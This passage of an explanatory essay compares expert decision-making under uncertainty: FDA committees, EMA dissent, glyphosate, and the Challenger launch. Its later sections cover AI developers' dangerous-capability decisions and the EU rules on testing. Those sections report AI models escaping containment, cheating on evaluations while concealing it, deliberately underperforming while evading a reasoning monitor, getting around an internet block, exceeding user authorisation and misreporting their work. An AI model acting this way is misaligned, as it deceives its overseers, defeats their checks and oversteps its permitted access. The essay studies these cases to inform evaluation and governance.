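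| Product | Committee vote | FDA decision |
|---|---|---|
| Camizestrant, for breast cancer | 6 to 3 against | Accelerated approval, reported in September |
| Tudriqev, for melanoma | 10 to 3 in favour | Accelerated approval in August |
| Deramiocel, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy | 9 to 3 against | Refused in November |

One decision in three departed from the committee's vote, but that count leaves out most of what happened. After the camizestrant vote, AstraZeneca supplied further analyses at the FDA's request. Fierce Biotech's *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca’s breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote* reports that these analyses linked the clearance of tumour DNA from patients' blood to later outcomes. Free Press Journal's *AstraZeneca’s Breast Cancer Drug Etcamah Gets US FDA Approval* says the approval came "despite an earlier advisory panel rejection", but the panel had not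 seen all the evidence. The main trial result, a 56% lower risk of the disease progressing, had not changed, according to Everson (2026) in *AstraZenca’s Etcamah combination therapy given FDA Accelerated Approval for breast cancer*.

In the Tudriqev case, following the committee meant overruling the FDA's reviewers. According to a 6 August memo described in BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again*, the reviewers had agreed to reject the drug for a third time. A senior official approved the drug, citing the committee's advice among other reasons and acknowledging the remaining uncertainties. A trial meant to confirm the benefit should report its main results in 2030.

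The FDA's refusal of deramiocel matched the vote but was not based on it alone. Capricor said both of its trials had met their main goals, while the FDA said the larger one had not (BioSpace, *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection*). The FDA also accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*).

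Committees did not always side with FDA staff. In July 2026, staff advised against letting pharmacies make up medicines from any of seven unapproved peptides, and the committee backed six of them. Mondaq's *Compounded Peptides On The Loose* gives the vote on three of the six as 8 to 6 with one abstention, so one changed vote would have made a tie. By contrast, BioSpace's *Moderna’s mRNA flu shot wins unanimous support at FDA adcomm* reports a 9 to 0 vote in June for a vaccine that the FDA had briefly refused to review. The FDA does not seem to be abandoning committees. Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026) reports that the agency began a national effort to recruit members on 30 September.

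### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques, clumps of protein in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients each. The company stopped both early, in March 2019, because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail.

Later that year, Biogen analyzed more data and announced that EMERGE had succeeded after all. Patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did very slightly worse than those on placebo.

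FDA reviewers disagreed about what this meant. The clinical side found EMERGE persuasive and thought ENGAGE might have failed partly because too few of its patients had received the full high dose for long enough. The statistical reviewer objected that this explanation came after the results were known, and that one trial contradicted the other. In ENGAGE, the low dose had also done better than the high dose, which underdosing does not easily explain.

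The advisory committee met in November 2020. The FDA asked whether EMERGE, viewed "without regard for" ENGAGE, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. Setting ENGAGE aside makes the evidence look much stronger. With 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate, one success in one trial has a likelihood ratio of 36, but exactly one success in two trials has a ratio of only 3.7. If 5% of Alzheimer's drugs at this stage work, the single success raises the probability that this one works to 65%, while the record of both trials raises it to only 16%.

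The committee was not persuaded even on the FDA's terms, with one member voting yes, eight voting no and two uncertain. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes on whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness in light of everything else.

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, through accelerated approval, using the removal of amyloid plaques as a surrogate endpoint. Officials had told the committee at its meeting that they were not using amyloid in this way, so the members never voted on the reasoning behind the approval. The most closely related vote was on whether Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected the underlying biology of the disease. Five members said yes and six were uncertain.

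Three members resigned in protest, including Aaron Kesselheim, a co-author of the study by Daval and colleagues. The approval was shocking partly because approvals after an unfavourable vote were rare. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* cites a study that found only six in six years.

In April 2022 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, limited coverage of aducanumab mainly to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial. It said its reasons were commercial and unrelated to safety or effectiveness. By then, patients in a trial of lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, had declined 27% less than those on placebo. That result gave some support to the FDA's view that removing plaques was likely to help patients. Whether aducanumab itself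 helps them is still unknown, because the trial that might have settled the question never finished.

### Majority opinions and divergent positions in Europe

The European Medicines Agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) has members nominated by each EU country, plus a few additional experts. EU law requires it to seek a scientific consensus. If it cannot reach one, its opinion consists of the majority's position and the divergent positions, with the reasons for them. The agency publishes these in its assessment report, with the names of the members who disagreed. The European Commission then makes the legal decision and nearly always follows the committee.

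FDA committee members explain their votes orally, often in a few sentences. Dissenters on the CHMP, the European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines, can write a divergent position, a short argument against the majority that is attached to the document the majority relies on. A doctor or another regulator can then see whether the dissenters doubted the drug's benefit, feared a side effect or wanted a narrower group of patients. However, most CHMP members come from national regulators, so they are less independent of the system they advise than the FDA's outside experts are.

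A company that receives a negative opinion can ask for a re-examination within 15 days. It must then submit detailed grounds, and the committee appoints a different lead assessor. The re-examination covers only the points the company raises and uses only the data available the first time. The opinion can therefore change only if the committee interprets the evidence differently or the company changes its request.

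The committee gave aducanumab a negative opinion in December 2021. Biogen asked for a re-examination but withdrew its application in April 2022, before the committee finished. Lecanemab also received a negative opinion, in July 2024, mainly because of the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. On re-examination, the committee recommended it for a narrower group that excluded people with two copies of a gene variant that raises this risk. The trial data had not changed, but the balance of benefit and harm was better in the smaller group.

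### Glyphosate, and different answers from different bodies

Sometimes two expert bodies publish conflicting conclusions and neither can overrule the other. In March 2015, the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard.

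| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identify whether something can cause cancer | Advise on whether the EU should keep approving a pesticide |
| Substance | Glyphosate and the products that contain it | Mainly glyphosate itself |
| Studies | Published or otherwise publicly available | Also unpublished studies submitted by companies |
| Exposure | Does not estimate the risk at ordinary doses | Sets safe levels of intake |

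A common explanation for why IARC and EFSA reach different conclusions is that IARC assesses whether something can cause harm at all (hazard), while EFSA assesses how likely harm is at the doses people receive (risk). IARC's categories rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger, so tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in its highest category even though smoking causes far more cancer.

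This explains only part of the dispute, because EFSA also reached a conclusion about hazard. The choice of substance explains some of the rest. IARC found strong evidence that glyphosate or products containing it could damage DNA, but EFSA thought other ingredients might have caused some of the damage found with the products. If so, both bodies could be right about what they examined. EFSA also had company studies that IARC did not use, including long-term animal studies.

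But IARC and EFSA also read some of the same animal studies differently. IARC gave weight to statistical trends in which tumours became more common as the dose rose. EFSA's experts noted that direct comparisons between dosed and undosed animals were mostly not significant, that the tumour rates fell within the range seen in earlier untreated animals, and that some increases occurred only at very high doses. Sharing every study would not have settled this disagreement, because it depends on which statistical test to trust. In EFSA's review, all the national experts except Sweden's agreed with the conclusion.

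Article 30 of Regulation 178/2002, the EU's general food law, requires EFSA to watch for possible disagreements with bodies doing similar work. When it finds one, it must contact the other body to make sure that both have all the relevant information and to identify the contested points. If the disagreement is substantial and the other body is an EU agency, a Commission scientific committee or a national authority, the two must work together to either resolve it or publish a joint document that explains the contested issues and the uncertainties in the data.

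The duty to write a joint document does not cover IARC, which is an international body. EFSA published its own account of their differences over glyphosate, which is useful, but EFSA was a party to the dispute. A joint document would have required IARC to accept the description of its position. The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate in 2017 and again in 2023, the second time for ten years.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

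On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised NASA to wait because temperatures were forecast to fall below freezing. Rubber O-rings sealed the booster joints, and the engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would let hot gas escape. They recommended against launching below 12°C, the joint temperature on the coldest flight so far.

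In a phone call, NASA managers challenged Thiokol's recommendation against launching Challenger. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four Thiokol managers then voted to approve the launch without asking the engineers to vote. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

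Contractors normally had to convince NASA that a launch was safe. Thiokol's engineers later told the presidential commission on the accident that this time they had felt required to prove it was unsafe. They could not, because they had data from only a few cold flights. But they should not have needed to, because if losing a shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as a short delay, an additional 0.1% risk from the cold is enough to justify waiting.

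The evidence was also stronger than it seemed in the discussion. The engineers and managers had looked mainly at flights with damaged O-rings, and these had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The commission added the flights without damage. O-rings had shown heat damage on all four flights at 17°C or below, but on only 3 of 20 at 19°C or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would be about a 0.3% chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage.

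The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know about the engineers' objections. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia was lost after foam struck its wing during launch. The investigation board found that engineers worried about the wing had again needed to prove that the situation was unsafe.

NASA now has a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, say they disagree but support it, or ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, and each adds its position, reasons and recommendation. They take this to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal further, up to NASA's administrator. Engineering and safety staff report through a separate chain of authority from the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

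In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both went on record against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might break off again. The administrator overruled them, reasoning that the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. They did not appeal, since they accepted that the risk was mainly to the vehicle. The flight succeeded, though one success is little evidence of whether the risk was acceptable. The administrator knew who objected and why, unlike the person who made the decision to launch Challenger in 1986.

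### Votes, written dissent and appeals

A vote makes quiet members commit themselves, but the result depends on who may vote. The decision by Thiokol's managers was unanimous because no engineer took part. A vote also ignores how sure people are, so it can reject a drug that the average estimate would support. Suppose each of nine members will support a drug only if they think it is at least 50% likely to work. If six put the probability at 45% and three at 90%, the committee rejects the drug by 6 to 3, although the average probability is 60%.

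Written dissent preserves the reasoning only of people willing to write it. If ten engineers share a doubt and each has an independent 10% chance of filing a formal dissent, there is a 35% chance that nobody files one, which a manager could mistake for agreement. Asking everyone for their view, as the FDA's committees do, avoids this problem, and having them answer simultaneously makes it harder for junior people to follow their superiors. But voting in public can put pressure on members, especially when patients who want the drug are in the audience.

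Appeals can correct mistakes, but usually only the kind that someone has a reason to contest. Suppose the CHMP considers 100 drugs that deserve approval and 100 that do not, and judges each group with 90% accuracy. It wrongly refuses 10 and wrongly approves 10. If every refused company asks for a re-examination, and the second review is as accurate as the first and independent of it, wrongful refusals fall from 10 to 1, but wrongful approvals rise from 10 to 19. The real changes would be smaller, because much the same committee reads the same data. Patients harmed by a wrongful approval have no equivalent right to a re-examination. NASA engineers, by contrast, tend to appeal to stop a launch, so their appeals usually reduce wrongful approvals but cause more delays.

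## How AI developers decide when evaluations are inconclusive

An AI developer that wants to release a model also judges the evidence itself, as NASA does for its launches, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's approval. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework for handling dangerous abilities in its models, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

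### From threshold to sign-off

Under these frameworks, a developer first decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which is a description of a dangerous ability. If it has, the developer decides whether the model's safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, reduce the risk enough.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report it published with Claude Mythos 5, describes the company's process. Specialists test several versions of the model and write up what they find, and colleagues comment on the findings. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final determination.

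At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides whether they are sufficient. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework set an "alert threshold" below each dangerous level of ability, so that a test would trigger a response before a model reached that level. A governance body then had to approve the case for safety before general release.

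The table paraphrases some of the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI applied in 2026.

| Threshold | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon |
| OpenAI, High in biology | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat |
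| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

None of these thresholds contains a number, so someone has to judge what counts as "significantly" or "many". Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more specific, because one of its criteria is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. Applying that criterion still requires someone to judge how much of any acceleration AI has caused.

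### Where the numbers are

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an "indicative threshold" for each of four tests of whether Astra could help a novice with laboratory work. The thresholds are based on human experts' scores.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
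| Knowledge usually gained by experience | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. The treatment of refusals determines the third result. Based on the two scores, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. If it had answered the refused questions as accurately as the rest, it would have scored about 86%, so it would pass the threshold even without the most cautious assumption, that it could have answered all 16 correctly.

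Astra exceeded three of the four indicative thresholds, which inform OpenAI's decision but do not determine it. OpenAI "precautionarily" treated Astra as High in biology. It added that laboratory studies might change this conclusion, and that two of the three tests Astra passed may be too easy to distinguish between current models.

### The "cannot rule out" rule

When the evidence is unclear, a developer can apply the safeguards for a threshold unless it can show that the model is below that threshold. An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, let the company keep its lighter safeguards for a model only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This works like a guard band, though nobody has measured how wide the band should be.

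The rule makes sense when leaving out a necessary safeguard is much worse than applying an unnecessary one, because even a small chance that the model has crossed the threshold then justifies the safeguard. Unnecessary safeguards still do harm by blocking legitimate work.

Anthropic followed this approach with Mythos 5 and CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. The automated results were mixed. The model scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.56, compared with an expert average of 0.22. On a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, it succeeded for 2 of 10 pathogens, short of even the "low concern" level. Anthropic said it would classify such a model as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary.

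### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of strong test results. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused internal projects that did not meet stricter security controls.

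Other OpenAI models had already escaped containment in July, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks after the incident, including some of Astra's, and held back a larger training run until 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and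 used two previously unknown flaws.

The more direct evidence came from trials on real software. Human experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also started with an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system and gained full control of the system within 12 hours.

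Results from Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for hacking ability, were less clear. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Seven failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 35%, so they do not outweigh two demonstrated successes. The two successes do not strictly show that Astra can break into "many" hardened systems either. Given this doubt, OpenAI chose the stricter classification.

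The developer released Astra two days later with restrictions on its cyber abilities. By default, the model completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw can be used in an attack. With Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%.

OpenAI also had to judge whether these safeguards "sufficiently minimise" the risk. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get around its cyber restrictions. If refusals were the only protection and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of succeeding within 26 attempts. OpenAI therefore added filters, account bans and monitoring. Four outside firms found no way around the combined safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. This finding supports the decision to release, but the test results do not give a probability of serious harm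 that OpenAI could compare with a limit.

The Critical finding is easier to trust than OpenAI's conclusions about what Astra cannot do, because a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser the way it can fake a poor test score. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, though it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect such underperformance. The experiment does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it weakens the evidence that the model is below the Critical threshold in biology.

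### Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, although it thought the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". CB-2 requires a model to replace rare experts, not just to help them. A model could therefore make a weapons programme faster and more likely to succeed without crossing the threshold, if the programme still needed to recruit a leading specialist.

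Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from an exercise on crop disease. Six teams, each with a biologist and someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

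Generalist teams took the top two places, but this would happen 20% of the time if specialist knowledge made no difference, so it is weak evidence that the generalists were better. Anthropic was concerned because the specialists had no visible advantage. But all six teams used Mythos 5, so the exercise could not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

Anthropic gave more weight to two weaknesses. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes carrying out plans after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

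These weaknesses are directly relevant to whether the model can replace a leading expert. Anthropic also relied on two more general arguments, that AI models tend to do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best scientific work from them takes considerable expertise. Both are plausible, but a developer could use them to discount almost any worrying test result. The second argument is also less reassuring for CB-2 than for CB-1, because a well-resourced team could hire people who know how to use the model.

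Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether the biological designs would work because it could not build and test them. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, this uncertainty would be a reason to treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "near the border" of CB-2, which is hard to reconcile with being "sufficiently far away" from it. Anthropic therefore gave the model the benefit of the doubt on CB-2 but not on CB-1.

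The safeguards reduced the practical difference between the two verdicts. Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Mythos 5 and released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with extra filters. Anthropic later said it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. But the filters would not stop someone who stole the model. Anthropic kept its existing security controls and thought a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model. It judged the overall risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

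In September, Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version.

### What staff and outside experts contributed

In these two system cards, outside experts supplied evidence and helped set thresholds, but company officials decided the close cases. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set indicative thresholds for three new tests of Critical biological ability. The tests measure how well a model can predict the effects of changes to a protein, which animal cells a virus can enter, and how a virus and its host evolve together. Astra scored below the threshold on all three, with 0.40 on the first against a threshold of 0.60.

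OpenAI does not say what it asked the 14 experts or give the range of their answers. If half of them had suggested a threshold of 0.35 for the first test, Astra's 0.40 would be much less reassuring. OpenAI called the thresholds preliminary and expected to change them. It had started work on replacing its older tests before it began testing Astra, so Astra's results do not seem to have prompted the change.

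A fourth test shows how the choice of threshold can change the way a result is judged. Anthropic and OpenAI both use tests from Dyno Therapeutics that ask a model to predict whether altered virus shells will assemble properly. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model beats a simple use of ESM-2, a free protein-prediction program. OpenAI's indicative threshold is 0.60, about twice ESM-2's score of 0.29. Astra scored 0.53, well above ESM-2 but below OpenAI's threshold. The two versions of the test give models different data and score them differently, so Astra might score higher or lower on Anthropic's version.

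Anthropic relied on several small panels for its CB-2 decision. Besides the six crop disease teams, seven chemists used Mythos 5 to work on a novel chemical agent, and three others had only the internet. Outside specialists graded the results. Because the comparison group had only three people, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result considerably. The Responsible Scaling Officer, not the graders, then decided whether the model had crossed the threshold.

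To judge whether Mythos 5 could automate research, Anthropic relied partly on its staff's experience with the model. After extensive internal use, it concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It documented specific failures, including a case in which the model claimed to have tested its work from beginning to end but had not. This experience is directly relevant to whether the model can do the staff's jobs, but Anthropic chose the examples, and a list of failures does not show how often the model succeeded. METR, which tested the model externally, reached a conclusion consistent with Anthropic's.

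An error in the verdict on Mythos 5 could carry over to later models. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 5 for automated research because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. The comparison saves work and is reasonable if that verdict was right.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and a measurement that failed

In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

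| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The problem resembles the dispute over inconclusive answers in firearms studies, but the effect is much larger. A model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to complete it honestly, so counting all such attempts as failures tends to underestimate the model's ability, and counting them all as successes tends to overestimate it. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

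METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It thought Sol was not far ahead of other leading models because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and the scores OpenAI supplied from other tests.

The trend works like a base rate. Most new models have been close to it, so a new one probably will be too. But a dangerous-capability evaluation should detect a model that has jumped far ahead, which the trend alone would never reveal. The test scores could, but METR was relying on the developer for them.

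METR's conclusion is still probably right, because fully automating AI research is much harder than completing a software task that takes a person a day or even a week. The margin would be smaller if the highest estimate, 270 hours, were correct, since Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates that to nearly seven working weeks. OpenAI's later tests also support METR's conclusion. In September, the company judged that Astra, a more capable model, was below even its High threshold for self-improvement. This evidence also comes from OpenAI, so the conclusion still depends on the developer's information.

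METR had a firmer basis for its earlier review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had estimated that model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and could compare the estimate with the trend. For Sol, METR had to use the trend in place of a measurement.

METR also disclosed limits on its independence. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR reported that this review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

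METR's view of Sol's misbehaviour shows how the same result can support opposite conclusions. Sol cheated openly and sometimes tried to conceal what it had done. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

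About ten weeks later, OpenAI reported a result of this kind. Sol had tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of a set of simulated tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra was better aligned, meaning more likely to act as people intended. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. An attempted break-in is visible in a model's actions even if its reasoning reveals nothing, so Astra did behave better in these tests. It is unclear whether it would behave as well when it did not suspect a test.

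### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done.

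The decision involved a trade-off, because greater persistence makes an AI agent more useful but also gives it more chances to exceed its instructions. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks but sometimes carried on without asking permission.

OpenAI made this decision without finding a new dangerous ability. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original newspaper report did not name. Comparing a model with its predecessor is easier than defining an acceptable level of deception, because the developer can run both models on the same tasks, but the comparison works only if the predecessor was safe enough.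 Outsiders cannot tell how much worse the new model was or whether OpenAI set its standard before seeing the results.

That same month, OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. A different model had got around a block on internet access during training on 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. The pause was about whether OpenAI could safely continue its own work with these models, whereas the cancelled launch was about whether the public should have one.

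### Judgment by an interested party

A fixed numerical rule would have had to rely on flawed tests, without experts who can notice the flaws. In one protein test that OpenAI has now retired, some early versions of a model used the name of a setting in the test environment to work out how many correct answers to expect. Mythos 5 scored lower than an earlier model on a virology task partly because its answers were shorter and skipped small steps that earned marks. Anthropic did not think the lower score reflected a real loss of ability.

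But judgment also lets a company explain away a result it dislikes. Each developer earns money from releasing models, chooses most of the tests and decides what an ambiguous result means. If its staff look harder for flaws in tests that would delay a launch than in tests that would permit it, their conclusions will tend to favour release, even if they act in good faith and every objection is sound.

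OpenAI and Anthropic resolved several of the doubts described here in favour of caution. Caution is stronger evidence of good judgment when a company gives up more for it. Anthropic gave up relatively little by treating Mythos 5 as CB-1, because it had already applied the corresponding filters to its other recent models. OpenAI gave up more when it delayed Astra and when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference. Even so, these decisions do not show how the companies handle borderline cases that never become public.

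Changing the rules while judging a model worsens the conflict of interest. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, after the "cannot rule out" announcement and before the Critical designation, that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI used the same two-part definition of Critical in both, so it did not move the threshold for Astra. It may also have good reason to revise the framework, which it first published in 2023, when models were far less capable. But a developer that revises its thresholds as its models approach them needs to show that the old and new versions would lead to the same decision, or explain why the decisions should differ.

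A developer could reduce the risk of bias by choosing its decision rule before testing, as measurement laboratories do. For CB-2, Anthropic could have specified which results from generalist teams, working with and without the model, would lead it to conclude that the model could replace a specialist. Anthropic could still depart from the plan if a test proved faulty, but readers would see that it had.

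A developer could also record disagreement among its advisers. Anthropic presented evidence on both sides of its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5, but it did not report whether any of the specialists who advised its Responsible Scaling Officer thought the model had crossed the threshold. An FDA committee would have had to publish its members' votes, and a formal dissent at NASA would have put the dissenters' reasons in writing. Outside auditors with access to internal evidence and the right to publish could provide a stronger check, but the law determines whether developers must accept them.

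## What laws and outside evaluators require of AI tests

In the European Union, developers of the most capable AI models must test them for large-scale risks, and a regulator can keep a dangerous model off the market. In the United States, the main national commitment is voluntary. The table shows whether each document requires a test, how reliable the test must be, and who can block a release because of the result.

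| | Requires a test? | Required reliability | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with "systemic risk" | No error rate | The European Commission, under certain conditions |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Yes, for developers that sign it | "High scientific and technical rigour", but no error rate | The developer |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Signatories promise to monitor their models and use outside assessors | None | The developer |

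### How European rules describe a good test

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. One duty is to evaluate the model to find and reduce those risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Developers can follow a Code of Practice that spells out how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act. A developer who doesn't sign has to prove compliance some other way.

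The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It also requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A configuration mistake that makes a simulated network easier to break into reduces internal validity, because the score then partly measures the mistake. If a model helps novices write a laboratory protocol but not carry it out, a test of the writing alone has poor external validity as a measure of laboratory danger. A result is reproducible if another team can obtain it using the same method.

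The rules on elicitation are more specific, requiring testers to try to draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the relevant attackers could, and to minimise the risk that the model underperforms on purpose. This gives a regulator grounds to reject a low score if the testers made too little effort. But testers still have to guess how skilled the attackers are, and they may have no reliable way to detect deliberate underperformance.

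Developers must also define "measurable" levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and decide which levels are acceptable. They may express the risk itself as a probability or just as a word such as "moderate".

The Code requires the decision to include a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, later gains in ability and the possible failure of safeguards. It covers more than a guard band does, but the Code gives no formula for calculating its width.

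Suppose a developer considers the risk unacceptable once a model can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model solves 38%. Better elicitation raised the scores of the developer's last four models by 2, 5, 8 and 17 points. The new model passes if the developer adds the average gain of 8 points, for a score of 46%, but fails if it adds the largest gain, for a score of 55%. Both choices take past under-elicitation into account. The developer must describe and justify its margin in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so officials can at least see which figure it used.

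The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what a test looks like, but they are too few to audit it. If the scoring is wrong in 10% of attempts, there is a 59% chance that none of the five contains an error. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would need 29 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

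### When a model can skip outside testing

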